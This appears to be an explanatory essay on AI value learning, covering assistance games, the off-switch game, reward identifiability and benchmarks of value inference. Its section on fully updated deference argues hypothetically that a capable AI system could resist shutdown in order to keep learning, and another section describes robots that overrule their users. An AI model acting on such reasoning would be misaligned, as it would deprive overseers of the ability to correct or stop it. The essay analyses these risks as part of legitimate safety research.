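In simulated cooking tasks, where users had unstated preferences such as non-dairy milk, REVOIR satisfied 56% of new users' preferences when it had examples from other users. A model fine-tuned to ask questions satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions. REVOIR also did about 6 percentage points better than an assistant that always asked. In a separate question-answering test, it asked less when users could easily correct a wrong answer, since a correction gives it the same information.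 Ordinary reasoning models did not adjust in this way, and asked for fewer clarifications when they had more time to reason. However, other language models played all the users, and REVOIR looks only one question ahead.

M R and colleagues hid details from full descriptions of images and trained a small language model to recover as much as possible by questioning a simulated user. They then tested the model with people. In 456 sessions with 76 participants, it helped them match a reference image more closely, with fewer questions and in less time. The reference image gave each participant a fixed goal. People who are still working out what they want may not be able to answer the model's questions.

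Any such system needs an accurate estimate of its own uncertainty. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) studied models that place pieces according to ambiguous instructions. The models asked more often when their stated beliefs were more spread out, but this signal was too weak to predict their mistakes reliably.

### When the reason to ask runs out

The value of asking falls as confidence rises, from 0.4 for the delivery robot at 60% confidence to 0.05 at 95%. If interrupting lunch subtracts 0.1 from that value, the robot stops asking at 90%. This is sensible if its confidence is justified, because it will then be wrong only one time in ten.

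The quality of the answers matters too. In *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), a robot can take an action, switch itself off, or propose the action and let a person switch it off. Suppose the action is worth 1 if it is good and −1 if it is bad, and being off is worth 0. The robot is at least 50% confident that the action is good. If its confidence is p, acting is worth 2p − 1. If the person makes the wrong decision with probability e, leaving it to her is worth p − e. The difference is:

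> gain from deferring = (1 − p) − e

So the robot defers only if it expects her to be wrong less often than it would be. If it is 60% confident, it defers to someone who errs up to 40% of the time, but if it is 95% confident, she can err at most 5% of the time. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) points out the opposite risk, that a very uncertain robot will defer so much that it is of little use. Deferring can also be plainly wrong, as in Hadfield-Menell's example of a self-driving car that waits for a passenger who hasn't been watching the road.

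It can be good for supervision to end, because a person no longer needs to supervise an agent that has identified her reward function. *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin, Jiang and Singh, 2017) studies an agent that faces a series of tasks. A person demonstrates the right behaviour whenever the agent's plan falls short by more than a tolerance ε. If d numbers determine what she wants, the agent makes at most 2d(d + 1) × ln(4√d ÷ ε) such mistakes, whatever the tasks. For 10 numbers and a tolerance of 0.1, the limit is about 1,065. But Amin and colleagues assume that the true reward function is among those the agent considers, and that the person's demonstrations are optimal.

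Suppose the delivery robot's user wants the item at her mother's flat, which isn't on its list of possible destinations. She sees the robot heading for her home and shakes her head. In response, the robot rules out home and becomes 100% confident in the office, which is also wrong, so it assigns zero value to asking anything further.

On AXRP, Hadfield-Menell describes simulations of a similar problem. In the "obedience game", a person repeatedly tells a robot which of ten actions to take, and the robot can overrule her. If the robot knows about everything that matters to her, overruling her mistakes serves her better than always obeying. Irrelevant extra features do little harm, because the robot learns to ignore them. If enough relevant features are missing, it can become confidently wrong, and may even disobey on the first round. An order that looks foolish may be a mistake, or it may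 reflect something the robot can't represent, and Hadfield-Menell says that in at least some cases the robot can't tell which from her behaviour alone. If designers doubt they have covered everything relevant, he favours having the robot generally obey for a long initial period.

### Fully updated deference

Critics of assistance games have a more general objection, known as the problem of fully updated deference. Suppose an AI system considers three sets of human values equally likely, and acting on the right set is worth 1 while acting on a wrong one is worth 0. If it guesses now, it expects 0.33. If it lets people switch it off and manage on their own, it expects them to achieve 0.7 whichever set is right, so it allows the shutdown. But if it is capable enough, it can also stay on, watch people until it knows which set is right, and then act on that set, for an expected value of 0.95.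 In that case, its uncertainty gives it a reason to avoid being switched off, because it would learn and do less after a shutdown.

Making people harder to learn from doesn't help keep the system deferring. It defers because people's behaviour carries information about the right values, and that same information can remove its reason to defer. If no observation could settle which values are right, the system would gain nothing from people's guidance and would act on a fixed average of the possibilities.

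Defenders reply that if one of the three sets is right, the system is also right that shutdown would be worse. On their view, the outcome is bad only if the prior left out the true values or the system reasons badly about the evidence, and neither is a problem with deference itself. When Daniel Filan raises a similar point on AXRP, Hadfield-Menell answers that a system which had resolved its uncertainty by correct inference would not need an off switch. He adds that people's preferences may drift, which would leave the system something to learn, and that it is probably a mistake to build systems that end up as fully rational optimisers.

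The critics can accept most of this. They wanted an off switch because nobody knows how to write a prior and a human model that would lead to the right values, even with unlimited data. If the right values are not among those the system considers possible, it treats an attempt to switch it off as evidence about which wrong values to choose. Its uncertainty protects people only against mistakes that it already considers possible. That protection may still be worth having if systems still have much to learn and researchers keep improving the human models in the meantime. Developers could also inspect what a system has learnt before giving it any power to act.

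The objection is weaker when the robot learns the user's preferences about process. An instruction not to avoid her still applies after the robot has decided what to do with the parcel. The robot has to learn that instruction correctly too, but this is plausibly much easier than learning everything she values.

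## Can perfect prediction of behaviour reveal values?

A woman picks tea over coffee 90% of the time. Under the Boltzmann rule with β = 1, tea is worth ln 9, or about 2.2, more to her than coffee. But the rule also gives 90% if coffee is worth 2.2 more and β is −1, which describes someone who tends to pick the worse option. Or she may not care which she drinks, and pick tea 90% of the time out of habit.

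| Explanation | Value of tea minus value of coffee | Predicted share of tea | What to serve her |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefers tea, β = 1 | 2.2 | 90% | Tea |
| Prefers coffee, β = −1 | −2.2 | 90% | Coffee |
| Habit | 0 | 90% | Either |

All three explanations have an average log loss of 0.33, the lowest that any forecast of her choices could have. Watching her in new situations doesn't help tell them apart. Suppose someone offers her £1 to take the coffee and she accepts. Either she likes money and picks what she likes, or she dislikes money and picks what she dislikes. Reversing the signs of β and every reward leaves the predictions unchanged in any situation. The habit explanation can also fit her choices in every situation, but it needs a new habit for each one.

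Nobody would take the second explanation seriously, because people don't systematically choose what they like least. That assumption is sensible, but the system can't infer it from her choices.

### The easy goal inference problem

Earlier sections described errors that arise when the human model predicts behaviour imperfectly. Christiano sets these errors aside in an essay on what he calls the easy goal inference problem. He imagines a system with unlimited computing power and a table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations. The system must find any reasonable approximation to what the person wants. He considers even this problem wide open.

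With the table, the system could imitate the person perfectly. To do better than she does, it has to identify which of her actions were mistakes, and it can't do that just by making its predictions more accurate. Christiano therefore regards the model of people's errors as the main part of the problem. In a narrow task such as driving from one place to another, people are roughly rational and a simple error model is enough. He doubts that it is enough for designing a city or running a company. He also thinks cognitive scientists are more likely to conclude that the question was not well defined than to find the answer.

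### Any reward function fits any behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, turned this problem into a theorem. They describe a person as a reward function combined with a planner, which is whatever turns the reward function into behaviour, including all her biases and mistakes:

> planner(reward function) = policy

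The Boltzmann rule is one planner when β = 1 and another when β = −1. The system has an exact description of the environment and the person's policy, and has to infer which planner and reward function produced the policy. For simplicity, Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the policy is deterministic and that rewards lie between −1 and 1.

If the planner can be anything, every reward function fits every policy, because one possible planner ignores the reward function and always outputs the observed policy. A person with this planner would do everything out of habit, as in the tea example.

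The system can't avoid the problem by acting cautiously. Suppose the right drink is worth 1 and the wrong one 0, and the system doesn't know which is right. If it always serves tea, its regret could be 1. If it tosses a coin, its regret is 0.5 whichever drink is right, and no other policy guarantees less. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a general version of this result, which says that for any policy, some reward function gives the system at least half of the largest possible regret.

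### Why simplicity doesn't settle it

Many theories fit any set of observations, and scientists usually deal with this by preferring simple ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs the planner and the reward function. They show that three absurd explanations are close to the simplest that fit:

- The person wants nothing, and her planner just follows the policy.
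- She wants to do exactly what she does at each moment. The action in the policy has a reward of 1, every other action has a reward of 0, and she takes the action with the highest immediate reward.
- She hates doing exactly what she does, and always does what she hates most.

The proof starts from the shortest program that produces a planner and reward function fitting the behaviour. Adding an instruction to run the planner on the reward function turns this into a program for the policy. Another short instruction turns the policy into any of the absurd explanations. If the shortest program is a million bits long and the extra instructions add 200 bits in total, no absurd explanation takes more than 1,000,200 bits to write.

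A similar step reverses the person's values. If every reward changes sign, and the planner changes the signs back before planning, the behaviour stays the same. So another explanation, almost the same length as the correct one, fits the behaviour equally well but says the person wants the opposite of what she really wants.

The proof assumes a "reasonable" programming language, meaning one in which these extra instructions are short. Someone could design a language in which the correct explanation takes a single character, but they would have to know that explanation first. Armstrong and Mindermann also consider other measures of simplicity. Counting the program's running time doesn't remove the problem. Looking for the simplest reward function doesn't either, because nothing is simpler than a reward of zero. Looking for the simplest planner fails too, because "take the highest immediate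 reward" is very simple. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex would still allow one absurd explanation to cover half of the situations and another to cover the rest.

They conjecture, but don't prove, that the correct explanation is longer than the absurd ones. The correct explanation has to specify every bias and its exact strength. In one experiment, for example, irrelevant digits from people's social security numbers affected what they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. The correct explanation also depends on judgements that vary. Americans and Indians gave systematically different explanations of the same behaviour, and people assess their own values differently depending on the order of the questions.

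This part of the argument is weaker. The correct explanation contains more information than the policy, but it could still be the shortest way to generate the policy if people's behaviour does come from their wants and biases. The absurd explanations would then be slightly longer. A strict preference for simplicity halves an explanation's probability for each extra bit, so 200 extra bits would rule them out. A similar argument would cast doubt on physics, because "whatever happens, happens" is a short law for anyone who already has the complete history of the universe.

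But this appeal to simplicity gives little reason to reject the mirror image, in which the sign is reversed, because choosing the lowest number is as easy to program as choosing the highest. There is also little reason to expect the brain to have one part that stores rewards and another that plans, and the shortest program for a person's behaviour may not be divided that way either.

### What stays open when the planner is known

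Even if the system knows exactly how a person turns rewards into behaviour, it still cannot tell some reward functions apart. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out which ones, assuming unlimited data from a known environment.

One kind of ambiguity is potential shaping, which adds a bonus for entering a state and takes it back later. Each state s gets an arbitrary number Φ(s), and the reward for moving from s to s′ changes as follows:

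> new reward = old reward + γ × Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

Suppose a woman walks from home along the high street to a café. The discount factor γ is 0.9, and Φ is 10 for the street and 0 everywhere else. She gets an extra 9 for stepping onto the street and loses 10 for leaving it one step later, which is worth 9 after discounting. If she stays on the street for ever, she loses 1 at each step, and these losses also add up to 9 after discounting. Every plan that starts at home therefore has the same total as before. Anyone who read the new reward function as a description of her values would conclude that she loves arriving on the street, but a system that planned with it would choose as well as before, in this environment or any other with the same discount factor.

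Ambiguity also arises when an action has uncertain results. A drinks machine has a faulty button that gives tea half the time and coffee the other half, and pressing it is worth 1 to a user on average. Tea could be worth 2 to her and coffee 0, or tea 0 and coffee 2, or tea 101 and coffee −99. These differences don't affect whether she should press the button while it is faulty. But if an engineer repairs it so that it always gives coffee, pressing it could be worth 0, 2 or −99.

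Skalse and colleagues prove that this happens in general. If an action's possible results have different probabilities in the new environment, the data are consistent with any value for the inferred reward of that action. The proof requires a reward function that can value the same result differently depending on the action that led to it. If the designer assumes that a cup of tea is worth the same however she gets it, the system can learn its value from her other choices.

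| Data | What stays open | Enough to plan well in the same environment? |
|---|---|---|
| Choices by a perfectly rational person | Any change that leaves the same actions best | Yes |
| Choices by a Boltzmann-rational person with known β | Potential shaping, and shifts between an action's possible results | Yes |
| Comparisons of any two stretches of behaviour, with Boltzmann noise and known β | Only the rewards of events that cannot happen | Yes |
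| Comparisons of any two stretches of behaviour, without noise | The scale, and in some environments almost everything except the order | Not always |

Comparisons without noise may reveal only the order of someone's preferences, not how much she values each option. Suppose her choices between single drinks show that she prefers tea to water and water to coffee. If tea, water and coffee are worth 3, 2 and 0 to her, she should choose water over an even chance of tea or coffee, which is worth 1.5 on average. If they are worth 3, 1 and 0, she should take the chance.

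Economists have studied the same problem for decades under the name of dynamic discrete choice. With 100 states and five actions, a policy has 400 independent probabilities, because the five in each state must add up to 100%. A reward function has 500 values, one for each action in each state, so the policy leaves 100 undetermined, one for each state. This matches potential shaping, and *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) says that behaviour fixes the reward function only up to such a state-dependent potential. A common remedy is to treat the reward of one action in each state as known.

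Inferring a person's rewards from her behaviour assumes that the system already knows what she believes and how much she discounts the future. According to *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), behaviour can't determine beliefs, discounting and rewards together without further restrictions. When researchers already know the reward, they can use a person's choices to infer her beliefs instead. For example, they can do this for a player who is serving if she gets 1 for winning the game and 0 for losing.

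These ambiguities are much less serious than the one Armstrong and Mindermann found. Many don't affect the choice of action, and data from several environments can reduce the rest. But watching the tea drinker in more environments won't show whether β is 1 or −1. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) also shows how far a person may depart from each of the standard human models before the inferred reward function becomes wrong.

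### Bob the smoker

Steinhardt and Evans give a more realistic example of behaviour that doesn't reveal values. Bob has smoked for years, and would carry on even if there were a treatment that always worked. He may be in denial about what smoking does to his health, or believe he would start again whatever happened. The theory that he values smoking and the theory that he is addicted and doesn't value it both predict what he would do in a wide range of situations, including many that never happen.

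A system trying to help Bob might offer him a cigarette now and then if he values smoking, but it shouldn't if he is addicted. Steinhardt and Evans conclude that standard inverse reinforcement learning would not find a person's true values even with data from endless random hypothetical situations. People form a view about Bob using their experience of addiction, which is hard to write down as a formal assumption.

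As a partial answer, Steinhardt and Evans suggest looking at the choices people make on reflection. People's decisions tend to fit their values better when they have taken their time, consulted experts or tried out the options first. If Bob reaches for a cigarette 20 times a day but signs up for treatment after a month of talking to doctors and former smokers, his decision to get treatment is better evidence of what he values. On this view, predicting behaviour is enough if the system predicts the choices people make on reflection.

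This is much better than counting cigarettes, but it assumes that reflection brings people closer to their values. Someone also has to decide what counts as reflection. Bob might reach a different decision after a month with friends who smoke. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a study in which some people changed their minds about which choice was rational after hearing an argument for the other side, so the outcome can depend on which arguments people hear. Steinhardt and Evans add that the idea is still hard to turn into a practical algorithm that learns safely.

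### Adding assumptions openly

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that a system needs normative assumptions to learn a person's values. These are assumptions about the reward function or the planner that observing behaviour can't establish. One example is the assumption that β is positive, which rules out the tea drinker who prefers coffee but doesn't rule out the habit.

The results of standard methods depend on what they assume about how people choose. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* shows this for people who are still learning. If the system assumes only that the learner's average regret shrinks towards zero, it can't in general infer more than her favourite action in each state. If it assumes Boltzmann rationality, it can estimate the whole reward function, with an error that depends on how often she visited each state.

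Examples are one way to supply the assumptions. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) accepts the impossibility result and discusses learning the link from rewards to behaviour from cases where the rewards are known, as Shah and colleagues did in their grids. The method has to assume that the same link holds for new people and tasks, and someone has to provide the known rewards. Researchers know the rewards in a simulation, but they would have to decide whether Bob values smoking before the system could learn from his case.

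In *Learning human preferences*, Armstrong (2020) considers how few labelled examples a system might need to tell preferences from biases. Designers could label one case of a bias as a bias, and tell the system that people are at least weakly rational and often fail to think of options they have never seen. In his optimistic scenario, this gives the system a rough idea of what a preference is, which lets it learn much more from psychology papers, encyclopedias and novels. In his pessimistic scenario, preferences and biases are too entangled for a few labels to separate. The brain may use the same machinery for both, and some biases look more like tastes than like other biases. The system would then handle the labelled cases correctly and make large mistakes elsewhere, however intelligent it was.

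### Speech, eye movements and brains

The simplest way to find out whether the tea drinker likes tea is to ask her. Her answer is also behaviour, though, so the system needs a model of how her answer relates to what she wants. In the discussion of *(C)IRL is not solely a learning process* (2016), Armstrong gives the example of someone who says at gunpoint that she is perfectly happy. A system that assumed this person was fully rational would conclude that she enjoys being threatened. Most speech is far more reliable, but the system still needs some assumption about when a statement reflects what the speaker wants.

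A reply to Armstrong's 2020 essay suggests comparing what people do with what they approve of. For example, Bob smokes, but he might not approve of a system that offered him cigarettes. If his preferences affect both his actions and his approval, while some biases affect only one, differences between his actions and his approval are evidence of bias. This comparison could reduce the number of assumptions designers need, but it wouldn't detect a bias that affects actions and approval equally.

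Other measurements can help when choices alone are ambiguous. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, studies annotators who choose each of two answers about half the time. The answers may be equally good, or one may contain a serious flaw that is hard to notice. In his model, the log of the odds depends on the difference in value multiplied by the annotator's attention, plus a default tendency such as favouring whichever answer comes first:

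> log odds = default + attention × difference in value

Even with no default, choices reveal only the product of attention and the difference in value, just as they reveal only the product of β and the scale of the rewards. In a dataset of judgements about what people saw, Xing found that response times carried information missing from single choices about the size of the difference. Those judgements were much simpler than judgements about values, and a model still has to connect response times to what people think.

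Brain data might reveal more about a person's values than behaviour does. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine a poker player with a strong hand who calls a bet from a very confident opponent. She may want his money and think her cards are probably better. Or she may be attracted to him, want to flatter him by letting him win, and expect him to win because he seems so confident. These two possible reward functions are exact opposites, but both lead her to call. If she were a computer program, an engineer could see whether it estimated her chances from the cards or from her opponent's manner.

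This works only if the variables mean what their names suggest, and brain activity isn't labelled. Someone would have to work out which activity represents wants, which represents beliefs, and whether the brain has separate parts for them at all. Brain data can distinguish between explanations that predict the same behaviour, but the system still needs assumptions to interpret the data.

### How people manage it

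People infer what others want all the time, and often agree about it. They can recognise a goal from a failed attempt to reach it. In *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*, Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues built a system that does something similar. They gave it a model of a person as someone who plans only a little at a time, starts acting and then plans again, so it can infer a goal from a bad plan as well as a good one.

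Armstrong and Mindermann accept that people can work out what others want, and point out that their theorem applies to people too. If people can agree about what others want, they must share assumptions that go beyond simplicity and the behaviour they observe. This is good evidence that workable assumptions exist, but it doesn't show that anyone can write them down, because people use them without knowing exactly what they are.

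A system might be able to copy people's ability to interpret each other. In Armstrong's optimistic scenario, a few examples are enough for the system to find and use the part of human thinking that does this. In his pessimistic scenario, that part is as hard to separate from the rest of the brain as preferences are. People also agree only to a limited extent about what others want. They readily agree that someone running after a bus wants to catch it, but less readily about whether Bob really wants to smoke. On the questions in ambitious value learning, such as which creatures count, they may not share the assumptions at all.

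## Why might training for predictive accuracy neglect values?

Even perfect prediction doesn't settle what people value without further assumptions, and no real system predicts people perfectly. Every system makes some mistakes, and its training influences which ones. According to the underinvestment argument, a system trained for predictive accuracy will tend to make mistakes about values, because those mistakes cost it little. No single paper states the whole argument, and its premises come from different authors:

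1. Two very different accounts of what a person values may predict her behaviour almost equally well. Steinhardt and Evans argue this for systems whose model of people is slightly wrong.
2. A system with plenty of data and computing power predicts people best by describing them in more detail than talk of values does, so it may have no use for values. Some AI alignment researchers argue this.
3. A model that predicts better on average can lead to worse decisions. Lambert, Amos and colleagues (2020), in *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, found this for world models.

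The conclusion is that such a system puts less data, capacity or training pressure into the distinctions that identify values than it needs to act on them well. The first premise concerns a limited system, which might neglect values because they improve few of its predictions. The second concerns a very powerful system, which might bypass values because it can predict better by other means. The third explains why good average accuracy wouldn't prevent the damage in either case.

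### Ninety-nine dull days

In Steinhardt and Evans's example, someone does a boring task for 99 days to achieve an important goal on day 100. A system that models her as enjoying boring tasks predicts her behavior correctly on 99 of the 100 days. A system that correctly represents her goal could be right every day, but small errors in modeling how she pursues it could bring its accuracy below 99%.

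How much error it takes for the true theory to lose depends on how predictions are scored. When the score is the share of days predicted correctly, the true theory loses if it gets two days wrong, because the false theory gets only one wrong. Log loss can be more forgiving. The false theory does best by giving dull work a probability of 99% every day. Its loss is then 0.01 on each of the first 99 days and 4.6 on the last, an average of 0.056. If the true theory gives the same probability each day to what she actually does, it has a lower average loss as long as that probability is above about 94.6%.

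Log loss gives the true theory this advantage if the theory is vague about the details, but not if it gets them wrong. Suppose it predicts the wrong action on 1% of days and assigns each forecast a probability of 99%, which is the confidence its record justifies. Its average log loss is then also 0.056, and the threshold returns to 1%.

Steinhardt and Evans suggest that the problem may get worse as plans get longer. The table shows how large the true theory's daily error can be before the false theory predicts better. In the last column, the error is the probability that the true theory doesn't assign to what she actually does.

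| Length of the plan | Threshold by share correct | Threshold by log loss |
|---|---|---|
| 10 days | 10% | 28% |
| 100 days | 1% | 5.4% |
| 1,000 days | 0.1% | 0.8% |

These figures assume that her goal affects only the last day, but Steinhardt and Evans object that it would probably also affect how she works. Suppose the dull task is revising for an exam, and each evening she chooses between a chapter that is on the syllabus and one that isn't. She picks the one on the syllabus 90% of the time. A system that models her as simply enjoying studying assigns each chapter a probability of 50%, for a log loss of 0.69. A system that accounts for the exam can reduce this to 0.33. That improvement of 0.37 every evening is eight times the average daily gain, over the 100 days, from predicting the last day perfectly. If values affect most of what people do in this way, training for accuracy substantially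 rewards a system for learning them.

Steinhardt and Evans call the objection reasonable, but reply that simpler predictors have outperformed theories of an underlying mechanism before, notably in language modelling. The false theory can also be revised to fit the new evidence. "She enjoys studying, especially chapters on the syllabus" predicts her evenings just as well, with no mention of an exam.

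The two theories make different predictions when circumstances change. If she could reach her goal by a short cut, the false theory would predict that she carries on with the dull work. This makes it a bad theory even for someone who only wants to predict her, but training penalises it only if the data include people who were offered short cuts. The first premise is most convincing for situations that are rare in the data, and much less so for values that people act on every day.

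Steinhardt and Evans suggest that one remedy might be to identify the predictions most closely tied to the reward function and concentrate on those. If day 100 were weighted as heavily as the other 99 days combined, the false theory would score only 50%. But choosing the weights this way requires already knowing that day 100 is the one that matters to her.

### How training spends a limited budget

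Training for predictive accuracy puts too little into learning things that have a small effect on accuracy when learning them leaves less room for something else. Suppose one in ten of a household assistant's predictions is about whether a resident will have tea or coffee, and one in 100,000 is about whether she would accept a risky operation. The assistant starts by giving every option a 50% chance, and it has room to learn only one of her two preferences.

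She has tea 90% of the time, so learning this would cut the loss on predictions about her drinks from 0.69 to 0.33, and the average loss over all predictions by 0.037. Learning exactly when she would accept an operation would cut the loss on those predictions from 0.69 to zero, but the average by only 0.000007. Training on log loss therefore rewards learning about her drinks roughly 5,000 times as much as learning when she would accept an operation.

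Now suppose the assistant acts on its predictions. Learning about drinks reduces its wrong choices of drink from 50% to 10%, and learning about operations reduces its wrong choices of operation from 50% to zero. If both kinds of decision come up as often as the predictions did, learning about operations is more useful if a wrong operation is more than 8,000 times as bad as a wrong drink, which most people would probably say it is.

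A large neural network rarely faces such a stark trade-off, because with enough capacity it can learn both preferences. But it still needs examples of both, and a million predictions would include 100,000 about drinks and only ten about operations. Extra capacity doesn't make up for having so few examples about operations, although other evidence might, such as a conversation in which she explains how she feels about surgery.

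### The level at which values appear

The second premise is that a much more powerful system might predict even rare decisions well without learning anything it could use as a description of values. The argument for it starts from the way people usually explain each other, in terms of beliefs, wants and intentions, which philosophers call the intentional stance. This stance is more abstract than biology, since "she wants to stay healthy" doesn't describe her cells, but less abstract than the statistics of a population.

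According to this argument, scoring a system only on its predictions does nothing to keep it describing people in terms of what they want. If the system could track the nerve impulses that make a woman reach for her coat, it would predict her movements better than it could from her wish to go for a walk. With enough resources, training would therefore push it towards the more detailed description.

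An obvious response is to identify her values through words. Designers could train the system on video and what people write, then use the word "healthy" to call up the concept. Proponents of the argument doubt that this would work, because a system that categorizes things differently from people may also apply the word differently in new cases.

The level at which a system describes a person's values makes little difference at first. Today, a system that tries to keep a patient healthy and one that tries to preserve her organs would recommend much the same treatment. If machines could do the work of her organs better, a patient who cares about her health might welcome replacements, but the system that had learnt to preserve organs would oppose them.

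Critics find this too pessimistic. If a system understands the biology beneath a person's values, it may be able to express those values in biological terms. Visitors to a foreign country can learn a good deal about what people there care about, even though different brains store concepts in different ways. Every branch of machine learning has to deal with new cases, and if very capable AI requires much better generalisation anyway, the same improvement should be available for learning values.

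The critics also propose that the system find every reasonable way to extend what it has learnt, construct cases where these extensions give different answers, and ask people about those cases until few extensions remain. Machine-learning researchers call this active learning, and Mindermann and colleagues' questions about flights are a small example of it.

Proponents reply that generalisation covers several different tasks. A system may read digits in unfamiliar handwriting because they resemble its training data. A system that has learnt to convert the numbers from 0 to 20 into binary may still fail on 33. Learning to give better moral answers than the people who supplied the examples is harder still. Most progress has been on tasks like reading unfamiliar handwriting. The training data alone also don't determine how a system should generalise beyond them. Some training techniques help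 image classifiers by favouring smooth boundaries between categories, which works because real categories usually have them. For values, engineers would have to supply comparable knowledge about how people understand one another.

They also reply that people answer everyday questions fairly reliably, but on questions far from ordinary life they contradict themselves or give answers that fit their self-image. A system that asks about whatever it is least sure of may increasingly ask the questions that people answer worst, and treat their answers as strong evidence. Visitors to a foreign country have an easier task, because they can talk to their hosts about ordinary life. Even people who agree on all the everyday cases may disagree about a new one.

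The second premise is strongest for a learner with unlimited resources. No existing system has a record of the nerve impulses behind people's daily choices, and calculating behaviour from cells would take far too much computing power. Real systems therefore have to summarise, but they can do so without representing values, as when a shop predicts what a customer will buy from the purchases of similar customers. The critics' procedure, meanwhile, works only if the system considers the right extension, which was the problem for the delivery robot whose list left out the mother's flat.

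The exchange therefore gives little reason to think that training for prediction drives existing systems away from learning values. It gives better reason to doubt that such training reliably leads them to learn values, and this weaker claim is enough for the underinvestment argument. Some proponents suggest adding a term to the training objective that rewards a system for modelling people as people model each other. Nobody knows how to write that term, and if a system had to learn it from data, the designers would face the same problem again.

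### A test with values and surface features

*Deep Value Benchmark* (Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues, 2025) tested which of two explanations language models follow when both fit a person's choices. In one example, a patient always picks doctors who take the time to explain her options, and all of them have happened to be family doctors. An assistant that has learnt what she values would recommend any doctor who explains things well, while one that has learnt only the surface pattern would recommend family doctors.

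The benchmark creates such coincidences on purpose. In each example, a user chooses between two AI assistants that differ in a value and in a surface feature. One might avoid harming people and give frequent feedback, while the other corrects past errors and gives little feedback. The user always chooses the first. The test question then swaps the surface features, so the assistant that avoids harm now gives little feedback and the one that corrects errors gives a lot. The language model has to predict the user's choice. Its score is the share of cases in which it picks the assistant with the value the user chose before, and random guessing would score 50%.

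The values came from two established lists, the philosopher W. D. Ross's moral duties and the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's basic values. A language model suggested the surface features, and crowd workers rated them so the researchers could keep those that seemed shallow, widely applicable and neutral. The choices took place in eight settings, including healthcare, finance and law. Each of the 400 combinations of value, feature and setting had ten test questions. The models saw between a handful and 40 examples before each question.

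All nine models followed the value less often than chance, averaging 30%. Ashkinaze and colleagues then repeated the test on a smaller sample with two other prompts. One asked for step-by-step reasoning, and the other told the model to follow the user's underlying values when these conflicted with shallow preferences.

| Model | Plain question | Step-by-step reasoning | Told to follow values |
|---|---|---|---|
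| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 40% | 37% | 44% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | 34% | 30% | 37% |
| GPT-4.1 | 24% | 19% | 30% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 23% | 21% | 27% |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 35% | 21% | 38% |
| GPT-4o | 25% | 20% | 29% |
| GPT-4o mini | 27% | 23% | 28% |
| Llama 3 70B | 24% | 23% | 25% |
| Llama 3 8B | 37% | 30% | 36% |
| Average | 30% | 25% | 33% |

Reasoning made the results worse, apparently because the models' written reasons often focused on the surface features. Instructions helped only a little. Larger models did no better overall, and in three of five pairs the smaller model followed values more often. Giving the models 40 examples worked no better than giving them a few. The results varied more with which value was being tested. The models followed tradition in 51% of cases and concern for everyone's welfare in 42%, but rarely followed honesty.

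Ashkinaze and colleagues tested their materials on people. When told which value a user preferred, participants picked the matching assistant in 91% of cases. When given the value and feature behind each assistant, they matched them correctly 98% of the time. Language models scored 95% and 99% on the same tasks. So the models can recognise a value in a description once they know which one to look for, and their difficulty seems to be working out from examples which value is behind someone's choices.

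But none of the human experiments used the swapped questions, so there is no human score to compare with 30%. People might also go by the surface feature. The examples support both explanations equally, so they don't show which prediction is right. A user who has picked frequent feedback 40 times in a row may well want it. Ashkinaze and colleagues acknowledge that the value isn't always the reasonable basis for a prediction and suggest that differences between models may be more informative than the scores themselves.

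They also describe the perfect coincidence as a worst case. In real life, the patient would sometimes see a family doctor who rushed her, and not go back. If manner and specialty favored different choices five times out of 100, and she followed manner every time, a theory based on specialty would be right 95% of the time. The true theory could then be wrong in almost 5% of cases and still predict better, which is a wider margin than in the 99 days of dull work.

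The benchmark is therefore suggestive but indirect evidence for the underinvestment argument. It shows that these models tend to favour the surface feature in a tie, but not that training for predictive accuracy gave them this tendency, since the researchers trained no models and did not compare training objectives. All nine models had also been trained further after learning to predict text. They are old by late-2026 standards, and there appear to be no published results for newer ones.

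### When better forecasts lead to worse control

Researchers have tested the third premise most directly in model-based reinforcement learning, where an agent learns a world model from experience and plans with it. The designers supply the reward function, so the agent has no values to infer. The world model is trained to predict the next state as accurately as possible, and a planner then looks for the actions with the highest predicted reward. Lambert and colleagues called the gap between these two aims "objective mismatch", since the world model's training doesn't take into account which predictions the planner will depend on.

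They trained 1,000 world models for a task in which a cart has to balance a pole, and 2,400 for a simulated running robot. They then compared each model's predictive accuracy with the reward the planner earned using it. The planner tended to earn more with models that better predicted an expert's runs. This relationship broke down when they measured accuracy over the whole range of possible situations, most of which a competent agent would never encounter.

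Reward and accuracy also peaked at different times during training. On the cart task, some models earned less reward after further training even though their error on held-out data was still slowly falling. Designers usually keep the most accurate version of a model, which in these cases would have meant keeping one that earned less reward than an earlier version.

Lambert and colleagues then looked for a world model that was accurate but earned a low reward. They started with one that earned 176 on the cart task and adjusted its last layer, about 1% of its parameters, to reduce the reward while penalising any loss of accuracy. The reward fell to 98, and the model's predictions became slightly more accurate. The plans made with the original and adjusted models looked much the same except at one moment, when a small change in the prediction had a large effect on what the cart did. A model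 can therefore score well on accuracy and still fail in this way, but because the researchers searched for this failure, the result doesn't show how often ordinary training would produce one.

There is a theoretical reason to make world models accurate all the same. Wei, Lambert and colleagues (2023), in *A Unified View on Solving Objective Mismatch in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, cite a bound on how wrong an agent can be about the total reward a policy will earn. If the policy behaves as the agent did when it collected its data, the bound is:

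> error in total reward ≤ √2 × γ × largest reward ÷ (1 − γ)² × √(average extra log loss)

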